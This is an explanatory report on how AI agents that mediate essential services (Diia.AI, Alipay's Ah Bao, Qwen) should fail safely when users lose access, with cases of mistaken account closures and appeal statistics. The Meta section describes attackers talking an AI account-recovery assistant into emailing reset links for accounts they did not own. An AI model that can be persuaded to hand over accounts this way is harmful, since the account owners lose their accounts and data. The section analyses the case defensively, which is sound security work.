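# Designing AI-mediated essential services that fail safely for users who lose access

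## How one AI assistant comes to stand between a person and essential services

An AI agent answers questions and also carries out tasks for a person, such as filing a form or making a payment. Most people first used AI as a chatbot that gave advice and left the work to them. Since September 2025, a government and at least two large companies have put agents into apps that people already use to prove who they are, pay bills or deal with public offices. A service is AI-mediated when a person reaches it through an agent that logs in, chooses or pays for them.

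Using one AI assistant to reach essential services saves effort, because one typed sentence can replace a search through menus and forms. The assistant works through an account that requires a credential, meaning whatever a system accepts as proof of identity or authority, such as a password, passkey, card or digital certificate. That one login may control access to the person's money, identity papers and dealings with the state. A lockout occurs when a rightful user cannot use the account, whatever the cause.

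### What three agents can do

Diia is the Ukrainian government's app and web portal for public services. *What every government can learn from Ukraine's AI-powered public services*, an op-ed by Koval, a deputy minister of digital transformation, reports that more than 24 million people use the app and that Ukrainian law treats a digital passport as equal to a physical one. In September 2025 the ministry added an agent, Diia.AI, to the portal. At first it could complete one service, the income certificate. The user types a request, and the certificate appears in their account with an email notice. The OECD's *Diia.AI* (2026), an entry in a database of national AI policies, describes this as delivery in the chat "without extra steps".

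The phone app followed on 14 May 2026 with three services. *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026), from the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, lists them as a residence certificate for an adult, the same certificate for a child, and the payment of traffic fines. For a fine, the agent posts a notice in the chat with a payment link, and the driver pays. Diia.AI therefore produces documents from a typed request but does not move money. By March 2026 it also gave guidance on more than 150 services, officials told RBC-Ukraine in *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically*.

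Three million people used Diia's in-app agent in its first month, according to a ministry figure reported in EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month*. RazomUA's *Million in a Week* (2026) pointed out in May that the ministry had published neither an error rate nor a way to appeal the agent's decisions. Both matter because the agent produces documents with legal effect.

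In China the agents came from payment apps. Alipay, Ant Group's payment app, has about a billion users, and on 16 June 2026 it opened an assistant named Ah Bao by invitation. Cao reported in *‘Ni hao, Ah Bao’* that users can reach more than 10,000 everyday services by talking to it. These include government benefits, utility bills, transport and healthcare. Wu (2026), in *Alipay introduces AI-powered Abao*, adds that users must still explicitly confirm any transfer of funds. Alipay also does not let the AI manage savings and investments, as Caixin reported in *支付宝推出AI版 强调资产管理未AI化* (2026). At launch, The Paypers noted, the company gave no date for opening Ah Bao to everyone.

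The user's confirmation comes late in the process. *AI版支付宝来了，巨头们为何争相抢占超级入口* (每日经济新闻, or National Business Daily, 2026) describes a launch-day test in which one of the newspaper's reporters asked the agent, Ah Bao, for a particular McDonald's chicken burger. Ah Bao opened the restaurant's mini-program (a small app that runs inside Alipay), picked a nearby branch, found the burger, put it in the basket, chose how to collect it and went to the payment page. The reporter only had to approve the payment. The agent did less with investments. When asked to allocate the reporter's assets, it analysed them and made general suggestions, but it named no funds and could not invest.

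Qwen, a general-purpose chatbot app from Alibaba, gained similar abilities in January 2026. According to Alibaba (2026), Qwen can order food, apply discounts and pay through Alipay inside the conversation once the user has explicitly confirmed. For passport renewals, household registration and social benefits, it gives guidance and links to the official channels, where the user completes the application. A person who loses access to Qwen can therefore still apply for these public services, but without its guidance.

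Governments and companies both plan to let AI assistants do more. Alipay intends to launch a wallet agent that can handle recurring purchases, according to TechNode's *Alipay to launch an AI wallet agent for trusted AI payments* (2026). In Ukraine, Diia's AI will be able to pay fines by itself, according to the headline of a story linked in RBC-Ukraine's *Епоха AI-агентів* (2026), a column by the ministry's AI chief. An agent that pays every month without asking needs some form of mandate, a recorded permission to make certain payments, with limits and an end date. Such an agent can also keep paying after the owner has lost the means to stop it.

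### What people can still do without the agent

A fallback channel is another way to get the same service, such as a phone line, counter, card, cash or paper form. Ukrainian drivers can pay a fine at the scene, in the Diia app, through an online "Electronic Driver's Office" or at any bank, as a police official explained in UNN's *Drivers in Ukraine received clear instructions on how to pay fines*. For fines from traffic cameras, the Ministry of Internal Affairs of Ukraine lists its own website, app and Telegram bot in *The possibility of paying fines has been renewed on the official resources*. Proof of residence is also available in person. Грицівська селищна рада's *Інформаційна картка адміністративної послуги «Видача витягу з реєстру територіальної громади»* (2024), a service card from the council of Hrytsiv, a small settlement in the Khmelnytskyi region, gives the address and weekday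 hours of the counter that issues extracts from the register of residents.

Many people still use these other routes. According to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *A global case study from Google*, people requested a quarter of all income certificates in the chat on the day they became available there, so the other three quarters were requested elsewhere.

Alipay's users can return to the classic version of the app at any time, and the buttons for scanning a code and paying remain below Ah Bao's chat box. These options help if the AI breaks down or misunderstands, but not if the person's Alipay account is closed, since the classic version and Ah Bao open with the same account. Qwen's in-chat payments also run through Alipay, so the closure would affect a second app. The Alipay account is therefore a single point of failure, a component whose failure stops everything that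 depends on it.

A bank counter in Kyiv is the better backup for Diia because it doesn't depend on the same phone or login. But even separate channels can depend on the same underlying system. Infotech's *Parking fines are now available in the Diia and the Driver's Dashboard* describes an app and a website that both take fine details from a state registry. If the registry stops, neither can show the details. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables a service and its backup because the two share something.

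A fallback can also weaken more slowly. National Business Daily observed that Alipay contains so many services that people who need one once a year have to relearn how to find it each time, and Ah Bao removes that chore. A person who has only ever asked the agent will not know how to find the service when the agent is unavailable.

### One request, link by link

In its simplest test, the newspaper told the assistant to add 50 yuan of phone credit. Even this small purchase matters, because a phone without credit may not receive security codes or make ordinary calls. The request also goes through every step that a larger purchase would.

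Using the assistant first requires a charged phone with a working copy of Alipay and a connection. Someone who has run out of credit and has no Wi-Fi cannot send the request to buy more.

The owner must then log in, which requires a credential they still have and an account that Alipay has not closed. During the trial, logging in also required an invitation code.

The agent then reads the instruction. In the test it opened a mobile operator's page and moved to the top-up screen without further help. This required the AI model and its servers, a mini-program that still worked as expected, and a clear instruction, since the reporter found that the automatic sequence ran when the request was specific. In Ukraine, this step depends on a foreign supplier because Diia.AI uses Google's Gemini model on Google's Vertex AI cloud platform, though the Ministry of Digital Transformation keeps data from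 state registries out of that cloud. In October 2025 Dmytro Ovcharenko, a technical director at the ministry's AI centre, said that the team had planned for 150,000 requests a month on the portal and already expected 300,000. The ministry's *Our goal is to launch AI in the Diia app* (2025) quotes him naming scale, registry connections and security as the greatest challenge.

Payment is the step that requires the person's permission. The reporter had to confirm it by hand, which is possible only with money in a linked account and an owner who is conscious, able to use the screen and free to decide.

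The mobile operator provides the service, outside Alipay. It has to credit the right number, so its systems must work and its arrangement with Alipay must still be in place.

Finally, losing access can cut users off from their records. Alipay keeps its ledger of spending and income on its "Assets" page, behind the same login used to make payments, so a locked-out user cannot open it to show that money left the account. Diia does better, at least for income certificates, which RBC-Ukraine reports go to the user's email as well as to the Diia account.

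Different people can repair different links. The user can charge the phone, but only Alipay can reopen the account and only the operator can fix its own systems. The agent is the easiest link to do without, because a user can tap through the same pages by hand, but nothing inside the app replaces the login.

### Six ways to lose access

| How access fails | What has gone wrong | What may still work |
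|---|---|---|
| Lost device or credential | The owner has no phone, or no password, passkey or card that the system accepts | The account and every service behind it, once the owner gets back in |
| Closure by the provider | The provider suspends or ends the account, for good reason or by mistake | The phone and the network, but nothing behind the login |
| Outage | A system at the provider, or at one of its suppliers, stops for many users at once | Channels that do not share the failed system |
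| No connectivity | The user has no signal, power or phone credit | Cash, physical cards, paper documents and counters |
| Illness or control by another person | The owner cannot act, or somebody else acts in the owner's name | Everything, as far as the system can register, because the login succeeds |
| Insolvency or withdrawal | The provider fails as a business or ends the product | Only what the user can reach through another provider |

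A remedy for one kind of lost access can be useless against another. A spare phone with its own passkey helps someone who has lost their handset, but not someone whose account has been closed. Users can wait out most outages, such as the data-centre failure that took Diia offline, but waiting won't help if the company has gone bankrupt.

Account recovery, the procedure for giving a new credential to someone without a working one, can do harm in the wrong setting. An easy procedure helps a woman whose phone fell into a river, but it also helps a former partner who knows her date of birth and the name of her first school get into her account. A strict procedure keeps both of them out. This conflict has no general solution, and the provider usually has to settle it without meeting either person.

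The number of people locked out at once also matters. A call centre can help one person who has lost a phone, but when the app that normally handles most requests goes down, everyone turns to the call centre together. A phone line that copes well with individual lockouts may therefore be almost useless in an outage.

Illness and control by another person are the hardest cases to detect. After an outage or a closure, somebody knows that something is wrong. But when a relative holds an elderly person's phone and approves payments on it, the system receives a valid credential and a timely confirmation. Requiring the user to confirm every payment gives no protection here, because the system can only check that someone pressed the button.

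### What it means to fail safely

An essential service is one whose loss for days causes serious harm. Examples include access to money, identity, benefits, medicine, energy and emergency calls. The threshold of days is approximate, since losing access to emergency calls for minutes can be enough. Being able to pay for food is essential even though a particular order, such as a burger, is not. Whether a service is essential also depends on the person's circumstances. An income certificate is routine paperwork for most people but urgent for someone who must submit it by Friday to keep a benefit.

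No single response to a failure is right for every such service, and electric door locks show why. In a power cut, a vault door should stay locked so that thieves can't get in by cutting a cable, but a fire exit should unlock because people could die behind it. Manufacturers make both kinds of lock. One needs current to withdraw the bolt, so the door stays locked when the power fails. The other uses current, often through an electromagnet, to hold the door closed, so the door is released when the power fails.

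A vault lock fails secure, meaning it refuses access when something goes wrong. When a fire exit's lock fails, it can no longer keep strangers out, but people can still leave. Lock makers call this "fail safe", but the term is misleading for a bank account, where neither refusing access nor allowing it is safe in every case. Many office doors combine the two, so that during a power cut they refuse entry from the corridor but the inside handle still works. The alternative to failing secure is to fail operational, which means keeping a reduced but usable service running.

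If Alipay is unsure who is using an account, it has good reason to block a transfer of savings to a new payee or a change of the linked phone number. It has much less reason to block a bus fare or a payment to the usual electricity supplier, and none to reject an incoming pension. In Diia, an impostor who gets an income certificate learns what somebody earns, but a thief gains nothing by paying someone else's traffic fine. If one login controls all these functions, blocking it stops the harmless ones along with the dangerous ones. A service fails safely when each function stops or keeps working, whichever does less harm.

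Let *p* be the chance that the person logging in is an impostor, *L* the loss if the system lets an impostor in, and *H* the harm if it turns away the rightful user. Refusal is the better choice when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *H* / (*H* + *L*). Suppose the harm of refusing the rightful user is equivalent to losing 50 euros. If an impostor could take 5,000 euros, the system should refuse once the chance of an impostor passes about 1 per cent. If the most anyone can spend is 50 euros, it should refuse only above 50 per cent. These figures are invented, and any such calculation is weak because harms like a missed dose of insulin have no agreed value in euros. Still, the example shows how a spending limit reduces the loss from a thief while leaving the rightful owner something to live on. The harm of refusal also grows with each day, so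 a block that was sensible on Monday can be wrong by Friday even if the provider has learned nothing new about who is logging in.

Agents of this kind are too new for there to be much evidence about lockouts. Diia.AI was still in open beta when it reached phones, and Ah Bao began with invited users in June 2026. Most of the following cases therefore come from systems with a longer record, and each is documented well enough to establish what broke, what kept working and who had to provide a fallback. Apple and OpenAI closed accounts by mistake, and attackers abused account recovery at Meta. Synapse, a company that stood between banks and payment apps, collapsed while customers depended on it to reach their money. Ration shops in India check fingerprints before handing out food, and energy companies disconnect customers or go out of business. Several of the cases, including the ration shops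 and Synapse, involve no AI agent. They are evidence of what losing access does to people, but not of whether an agent would have made the loss better or worse.

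## Accounts closed by mistake at Apple in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026

Paris Buttfield-Addison, an Australian software developer and author of more than 20 technical books, had held the same Apple account for about 25 years when Apple closed it in December 2025. An Apple account puts many functions behind one login, as an AI agent's account does, though this case involved no agent.

The trouble began with a 500-dollar Apple gift card he had bought from a large retail chain to pay for online storage. He wrote on his blog, hey.paris (2025), that the code failed, and that the retailer suspected somebody had compromised the number and agreed to replace the card. Soon afterwards Apple locked him out, citing the terms of Apple Media Services, the contract that covers its shops for apps, music and films.

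Thieves often tamper with gift cards. PaymentsJournal's *The Problems Aren’t Over for Apple Gift Cards* describes how they photograph or write down a card's number in a shop and use it to buy Apple goods. The customer who pays for the card then enters a number that a thief has already used, and a fraud filter can mistake that customer for a thief.

After the closure, Buttfield-Addison could no longer access terabytes of family photos, or apps and media that had cost him thousands of dollars. His devices, worth over 30,000 dollars, could not sync or update properly. The MacBook Pro and iPhone remained partly usable, but he described the iPad, watch, earphones, television box and speaker as completely useless. He had backups, which protect files but do not make a device work when it needs a valid account.

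Ordinary support offered him no way to recover his account. Staff refused to give a reason for the closure, and when he asked them to pass the case to the executive customer relations team, they told him this "won't lead to a different outcome". One representative suggested he visit Apple's Sydney office and plead his case. A senior adviser told him to open a new account, but he feared that Apple would link it to the closed one and shut it too. He couldn't use Apple's system for sending documents to its staff, because that also requires an Apple account.

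He published his story on 13 December, and technology sites soon picked it up. On 14 December, someone from Apple's Executive Relations team promised to call the next day. On 17 December, TidBITS's *Compromised Apple Gift Card Leads to Apple Account Lockout* (2025) reported that he had heard nothing more for three days. On 18 December, someone from the same team told him that Apple had fixed the problem and that somebody had apparently redeemed the card before him. TidBITS's *Compromised Apple Gift Card Saga Ends Well, but Risks Remain* (2025) counted five days from his first post to the fix.

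heise's *Apple account blocked* credits the media reports with getting Apple to make contact. Friends inside the company had already tried to escalate the case without success, and the Australian regulators he had contacted take months to assign one. Still, publicity may not always be necessary. In a comment under the TidBITS article, a reader described a similar closure about two years earlier. Apple reversed it within days, after a support representative had promised to ask somebody more senior. Apple has not published its own version of events in Buttfield-Addison's case, so most of the detail comes from him.

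### OpenAI's mass suspension of 5 June 2026

OpenAI confirmed on its status page that an issue had caused "some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". The fault affected logins and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a third-party copy of OpenAI's updates, lists them with times. OpenAI began investigating at 13:26 UTC on 5 June and acknowledged the wrongful suspensions at 15:19. It declared a full recovery at 16:09, but three hours later it was still repairing subscriptions and credits, and at 21:19 it reported finding more affected users. It closed the incident at 06:16 the next morning, almost 17 hours after the start. It said it had restored the wrongly suspended users and emailed them, but did not give the cause or say how many users were affected.

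The OpenAI users had an advantage over Buttfield-Addison because a provider can see a sudden jump in suspensions, whereas a single mistaken closure looks like a correct one until somebody examines it. OpenAI could fix the error itself, without waiting for each user to prove anything.

Users' posts on OpenAI's developer forum suggest that the repair missed some people. Madbaron (2026), in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, reported appealing immediately and receiving an automatic refusal, while people who had not appealed got their accounts back. Support then told Madbaron that it could neither override a final decision nor process another appeal. OpenAI's staff disputed this explanation in the thread, writing that the ban came a day before the mass event and that a specialised team had reviewed it manually.

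One staff reply in the thread dates the mass suspension to 5 July 2026, almost certainly a mistake for 5 June, the date in OpenAI's status updates. Madbaron wrote of a ban in the previous week, "probably on Thursday". 4 June was a Thursday, whereas 5 July was a Sunday, and 4 June also fits the staff's remark about a ban one day earlier.

rvarella, in *Account Deactivated*, reported receiving a ban email on 5 June itself. OpenAI's staff first recommended a new appeal, which rvarella wrote was impossible to submit. They later answered that the relevant team had reviewed the account and would not restore it, and pointed to OpenAI's Privacy Portal for a copy of the data. In another thread that begins with the words *Account Deactivated*, a user described being told that the closure was an error and then waiting for access that never returned.

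Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether these users had broken its rules. But according to staff replies, support cannot start a second review once a final decision has gone out, which is a weakness in the procedure. A provider that discovers a faulty mass suspension should also reopen the appeals it refused before the discovery. Otherwise, people who appealed early could end up worse off than those who did nothing.

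### Disputed closures from June to November

More subscribers complained that their accounts were closed on 25 June. In *Pro account incorrectly deactivated in the June 25 incident*, Haruhi968 (2026) reported losing a $200-a-month account without warning. The user said that OpenAI refused an appeal on 30 June, an AI agent closed the support case as a duplicate within minutes, and a second appeal on 5 July failed within seconds. *Pro account mistakenly banned on June 25* (2026) describes another closure on 25 June.

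Haruhi968 quoted OpenAI's admission that it had incorrectly suspended accounts, but that statement is from 5 June. For 25 June, OpenAI's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) confirms only the fault named in its title, which the company fixed in about ten hours. That fault does not explain a deactivated login, because a user whose subscription ends should lose the paid features but still be able to log in. The refusal of the appeal within seconds suggests automation, although the system may have rejected it only because it was a repeat appeal and the first decision was final.

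新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that on 23 October OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher, who posts as @log4j, for "Cyber Abuse". He lost about 500 dollars of credit with it. Two days earlier he had published his analysis of the software in his own Samsung television. After protests online, an OpenAI researcher who posts as roon wrote that such blocks were mostly accidents, because the line is hard to draw. OpenAI restored the account on 3 November, 11 days after closing it, and apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" it.

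Within days there were new complaints. 凤凰网科技's *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026) collected several from Reddit and OpenAI's forum. One subscriber, whose account required a physical security key, found it closed on 7 November without any email. Another learned that OpenAI had linked their account to one it had closed earlier. This user denied having any other account and appealed, but was refused about an hour later. *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026), on National Business Daily's website 每经网, reported on 8 November that OpenAI had not announced the closures or published a total. OpenAI's support staff told users to appeal through the link in the ban email or the official form. These complaints don't show how many of the closures were mistakes.

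### What Anthropic's appeal figures measure

Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant, publishes counts of bans and appeals on its Transparency Hub. The table combines the February and August figures from Anthropic (2025) with those that Anthropic (2026) released in January. The last column is calculated from the rounded counts.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed on appeal | Reversals as a share of appeals |
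|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |

Anthropic granted 3.3 per cent of appeals, but this is not the error rate for all bans, because there were fewer than four appeals for every 100 bans. An innocent subscriber has more reason to appeal than a spammer with a hundred disposable accounts, so mistakes may be rarer among all bans than among appeals. However, some innocent users never see the notice, or give up and move to a competitor, and reviewers may refuse an appeal that deserved to succeed.

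If each reversal corrected a real mistake, Anthropic's figures for the second half of 2025 give a minimum error rate of roughly 0.12 per cent for bans, but no useful maximum. Anthropic would have published the same three numbers if only 1,700 bans were wrong and every one of those users appealed and won, or if 1 per cent of bans were wrong. In the second case, 14,500 people would have been wrongly banned, counting one account each, and at least 12,800 of them would not have got back in on appeal. Even the minimum is approximate, because some appeals may concern bans from the previous half-year.

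A provider could measure its rate of mistaken bans by having people who had no part in the original decisions review a random sample of bans. If the true rate were 1 per cent, a sample of 1,000 bans would contain about ten mistakes, enough to place the rate between roughly 0.5 and 2 per cent.

### Notice, reasons and human review

Providers have good reason to close some accounts quickly and explain little. A thief can spend a stolen gift card in minutes, and someone using an AI model to break into computers could finish during a warning period. A detailed explanation can also help attackers. If a provider disclosed that ten failed codes in an hour trigger a lock, thieves would try only nine. Some closures also protect the owner. OpenAI, for example, lists suspected break-ins among its grounds for temporarily suspending an account.

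Anthropic banned almost 7,900 accounts a day in the second half of 2025. If a person had to review each account for 15 minutes before the ban took effect, the company would need nearly 250 reviewers working eight-hour shifts every day.

Locked-out users want to know what they are accused of and to have a person review their response. The student-led campaign No AI Lockout began after Anthropic banned one student's father, who paid for its Claude Max plan. The campaign says the notice named no specific policy or action, no human replied to his emails in three to four weeks, and the final refusal was just as vague. On OpenAI's forum, the user rvarella asked how anyone could disprove an accusation without knowing what it was. No AI Lockout asks providers for clear reasons, human review, warnings where appropriate, access to data and a way to return, without asking them to abandon safety checks.

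Much of this conflict disappears if users get the reason when their account closes. The need to act quickly is an argument against advance warning, but a message sent once the account is shut gives a thief no extra time. A useful reason also need not reveal the detection rule. Apple could have told Buttfield-Addison on the first day that somebody had already redeemed his card. A thief would have known that anyway, but Buttfield-Addison and the support staff would have learned what his receipt needed to prove. @log4j at least knew the category of his supposed offence, so he could argue in public that his work did not belong in it. Some secrecy will remain necessary, for example where even a general reason would warn the suspect in a criminal investigation.

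Human review also becomes practical if it happens after the closure. Anthropic received about 280 appeals a day in late 2025, which nine reviewers could handle at 15 minutes each. More people would appeal if they knew that a person reads the appeals, but the number would have to grow enormously before reviewing them took as much work as checking every ban in advance.

TidBITS went further and called for Apple to appoint an independent ombudsperson, though it doubted Apple ever would. Someone outside the company would then judge whether it had made a mistake. Many countries already require notice by law before a bank closes an account or an energy supplier disconnects a home.

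### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, Regulation 2022/2065, puts part of what users ask for into law. It applies to online intermediaries that serve people in the Union, wherever they are headquartered.

Article 17 covers hosting services, which store information that their users supply. A host that suspends or ends an account because the user's information is illegal or breaks the host's terms must send the user a clear and specific statement of reasons, at the latest when the restriction begins. The statement must give the facts, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automated means and the ways to challenge the decision. A host is exempt if it has no electronic contact details for the user or is acting against deceptive commercial content sent in bulk.

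Articles 20 and 21 cover only online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, which spread their users' information to the public. Most small firms are exempt. Under Article 20, a platform must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after its decision. It must reverse the decision without undue delay if the complaint gives sufficient grounds, and it may not decide complaints by automated means alone. Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. That body cannot impose a binding settlement, but the user can still go to court.

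An AI assistant fits awkwardly into these categories. It stores a person's chats, which resembles hosting, but private conversations do not reach the public, so Articles 20 and 21 may not apply to it. Anthropic reports under the Act only for what it describes as certain features of Claude.ai. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) lists measures that include action against whole accounts and the blocking of illegal links in web search.

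The reason for a closure also matters, because all three articles concern decisions about information the user has supplied. A lock after a failed gift card looks more like a decision about payment fraud, so a European customer in Buttfield-Addison's position might have no claim under these articles. He lives in Australia, where the Act does not apply. The articles would also be hard to apply to OpenAI's suspensions of 5 June if those came from a technical fault and not from a judgement about anything users had written.

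### Closing one function or the whole account

Whatever the law requires, a provider can reduce the damage of a mistake by disabling only part of an account. Apple already treats a locked Apple Account and a disabled Media & Purchases account as separate conditions on its support site, each with its own reactivation request. In Buttfield-Addison's case, at least, this separation did not work. Apple representatives told him they had blocked only the media and services side, but his devices signed him out of iMessage and would not let him back in, his photo library returned repeated login errors, and he could not sign out of iCloud. He did not know why some parts still worked and others had stopped.

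The TidBITS reader whose purchasing account Apple closed kept iCloud under a different Apple ID, so the closure did not threaten his photos. This precaution is sensible, but few people would think of it before they needed it. It also does not prevent every loss. Another reader pointed out that anyone who uses an iCloud email address as their Apple account could stop receiving mail if Apple closed that account.

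Closures at OpenAI also spread between products. *Account banned with no warning, no explanation* reports that a ban on a company's organisation account also ended the writer's access to ChatGPT, Codex and a personal subscription. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* describes a narrower approach, in which Anthropic can put an organisation on hold while a member's own account stays in good standing. Banned users can still log in to appeal, export their data or delete the account, although Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. *No AI Lockout* complains that the banned father had no way to see or export his old conversations. Anthropic may have restricted his account or changed its procedure since then. Either way, the current arrangement is evidence that a provider can switch off a model and leave the login working.

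If each function is to stop or keep working, whichever does less harm, a provider that suspects an account might respond as follows.

| Function | Possible loss if the suspicion is right | Harm if it is wrong | Sensible first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redeeming gift cards | High | Low | Stop at once |
| Spending a stored balance | High | Moderate | Stop until somebody reviews the case |
| New requests to an AI model after suspected hacking | High | Moderate, higher for people who work with it | Stop until somebody reviews the case |
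| Receiving messages | Usually low | High | Keep |
| Reading old photos, files and chats | Usually low | High | Keep, without new uploads |
| Logging in to appeal | Very low | High | Keep |

The table includes the word "usually" because there are exceptions. If the stored files are illegal, the provider cannot leave them available. If an intruder holds the account, reading old photos and chats is no longer low-risk, because they may contain identity documents and passwords. A provider therefore has reason to lock more when it suspects a break-in than when it suspects a bad gift card, and it needs to know which of the two it is dealing with.

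Separation would be harder for an agent that also makes payments and files forms, because one model carries out every task. The provider would have to keep a second way to do those tasks without the model, as Alipay does with the classic version of its app. A customer barred only from Alipay's assistant could still pay an electricity bill in the classic version.

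## Account recovery and its abuse at Meta in 2026

Buttfield-Addison still knew his password, and Apple could end his lockout by reversing its own decision. When someone has lost their password, phone or both, the provider must first work out who is asking. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards institute, cover this situation for federal agencies' online services. Someone who has forgotten a password but can still log in with a passkey does not need account recovery in NIST's sense, since the passkey already proves who they are.

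Account recovery is a second way into an account, and an impostor will choose whichever way is easier. The login page can demand a strong credential, but the recovery procedure has to accept other evidence. If an account requires a security key at login but its provider will replace the key for anyone who knows the owner's date of birth, an impostor needs only the date of birth to get in. *SoK* (Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State, 2026) compared 77 published systems for recovering the cryptographic keys behind digital money and similar assets, and found that measures that help owners regain access also open new routes for abuse.

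### Why Meta let an AI assistant handle recovery

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had a long record of leaving locked-out users without help. In March 2024, 41 state attorneys general told the company in *Meta Account Takeovers and Lockouts* (2024) that they refused to act as its customer service. New York's office had received 73 complaints about stolen Meta accounts in 2019 and 783 in 2023. Thieves typically changed the email address and phone number on the account so the owner could not receive a reset link. Some then posted material that led Meta to close the account, so the owner had to contest both the theft and the closure. One small business recovered the $500 a thief had charged to its bank account but lost its main way of talking to customers.

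In *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (December 2025), Meta conceded that its support had not always met expectations. It had simplified recovery, partly by recognising users' usual devices and locations, and offered an optional selfie video as proof of identity. Meta reported that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30 per cent in the United States and Canada that year. It gave no figure for recoveries that handed an account to the wrong person, so it is unclear whether the procedure had become better at identifying owners or just easier to pass.

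On 19 March 2026 Meta (2026) began a wide release of an AI support assistant that could answer questions and carry out tasks such as resetting passwords. For people who could not log in, Meta started with selected cases in the United States and Canada. The assistant typically responded in under five seconds, at any hour. Meta wrote that people would keep a key role in the most critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. It did not mention recovery requests there, although a mistake in handling one can also leave a user without their account.

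### The missing check

Impostors abused the recovery system from 17 April to 31 May 2026. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains the fault. A locked-out Instagram user could ask the AI-assisted tool to email a password reset link. The system should have rejected any address that didn't belong to the account, but a bug in a separate part of the code prevented this, and strangers received links for accounts they didn't own.

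Emailing a code or link to an address can prove only that the requester has access to that mailbox. The provider also needs evidence from before the request that the mailbox belongs to the account's owner.

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) puts the official count at 20,225 people, 30 of them in Maine. SecurityWeek, a trade news site, reported the same total. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from the newsletter this week in security, describes it as "at least" 20,225, but Meta calls its count an upper bound. Meta counted every account that had no second login factor, had its password reset through the tool, and had a likely intruder afterwards. Some of those "intruders" may have been the owners. If all were thefts, impostors took about 460 accounts a day for 44 days.

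The count leaves out some affected users, those whose password was changed but whose second factor kept the impostor out. They presumably had to reset the password before they could log in again. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026) to users also warned that an intruder might have entered Facebook or Threads accounts connected to the Instagram account.

The best-known targets were the Obama White House's dormant account and the account of the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force, on which intruders posted pro-Iranian images. Krebs on Security (2026), a cybercrime news site, reported that the thieves also took short usernames that collectors buy, with an alleged resale value of more than half a million dollars. The cosmetics chain Sephora was another reported victim. Owners told 404 Media that they had no way to take their problem to a human (*Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to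 Give Them Access*).

Meta says it discovered the abuse on 31 May and switched off the tool the same day. It cancelled the outstanding reset links and made every potentially affected account pass a security check before anyone could use it. This stopped the thieves, but it shut out any rightful owners among the 20,225 until they completed the check, and other locked-out users lost the tool. Meta promised to repair the address check before relaunching the tool, and to review similar recovery procedures on its other platforms. It offered no identity-theft protection.

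The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* dates the emergency fix to 29 May, two days earlier than Meta's filings do, and traces the first talk of the method on Telegram to late March. Meta's filings are the better evidence for the dates of the fix and the known thefts, since the company had its own logs and was answering regulators. But if the method already worked in March, Meta's count would miss people whose accounts were stolen then.

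### Whether a second factor stopped the thefts

Two-factor authentication, the most common form of multi-factor authentication, requires a second proof besides the password, such as a code from a phone. The Decoder wrote that the attackers "bypassed" it "entirely". In early June, Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* made the same claim and included reports of further thefts after Meta's fix.

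Other evidence contradicts claims that attackers took over accounts protected by two-factor authentication. Meta told regulators that an impostor with a new password could log in only if the owner had not enabled it. Krebs on Security reported that the people who published a video of the attack said it failed against protected accounts. Their word is persuasive because they were advertising the method and had no reason to understate it. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) carries a correction from 10 June stating that attackers could trigger password resets on protected accounts but could not take them over. This explains the confusion, since an owner who received an unexpected reset message could reasonably have thought that the protection had failed.

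Two-factor authentication stopped this attack at login, but it may not stop others. The Decoder also passed on a report of another route, through Facebook's recovery process, that was still open when the article was published. An owner who loses the second factor needs a recovery procedure that works without it, and if the provider is careless, attackers can use that procedure to bypass two-factor authentication.

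### Chatbots, help desks and phone shops

Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI chatbots are as open to trickery as human support staff. In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) wrote that Meta had probably blocked this particular tactic, but argued that nobody can block the whole class of such tactics and that chatbots are therefore not trustworthy enough for this work. Meta said the tool had "functioned as intended" and that the error lay elsewhere.

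These views disagree mainly about where the decision belongs. If the language model decides whether a requester has proved ownership, Schneier's objection holds, because a persuasive message can change what the model does. If ordinary code decides and the model can only pass on the request, persuading the model does not change the outcome. Security engineers call the first arrangement a confused deputy, a helper that has more power than the person asking and can be talked into using it. Meta's explanation also suggests that the address check should have been in code the assistant could not override, and should have applied to every request, whether from a person, a form or a chatbot.

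Human help desks don't always verify a caller's identity, though The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* asserts that a human agent would have done so. In July 2025, the cleaning-products maker Clorox sued its contractor Cognizant over a 2023 cyberattack. Clorox alleged that help-desk staff had reset passwords and second factors for a caller without checking who it was, and it put the damage at $380 million. Cognizant replied that it had performed the narrow service it was hired for.

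A chatbot differs from a help desk mostly in scale. A deceived clerk makes one mistake at a time, and the next clerk may refuse, but an automated system with a missing check makes the same mistake for everyone who asks, at any hour. The automated system is also quicker to repair, because Meta could switch off one tool in a day, while retraining a call centre takes much longer.

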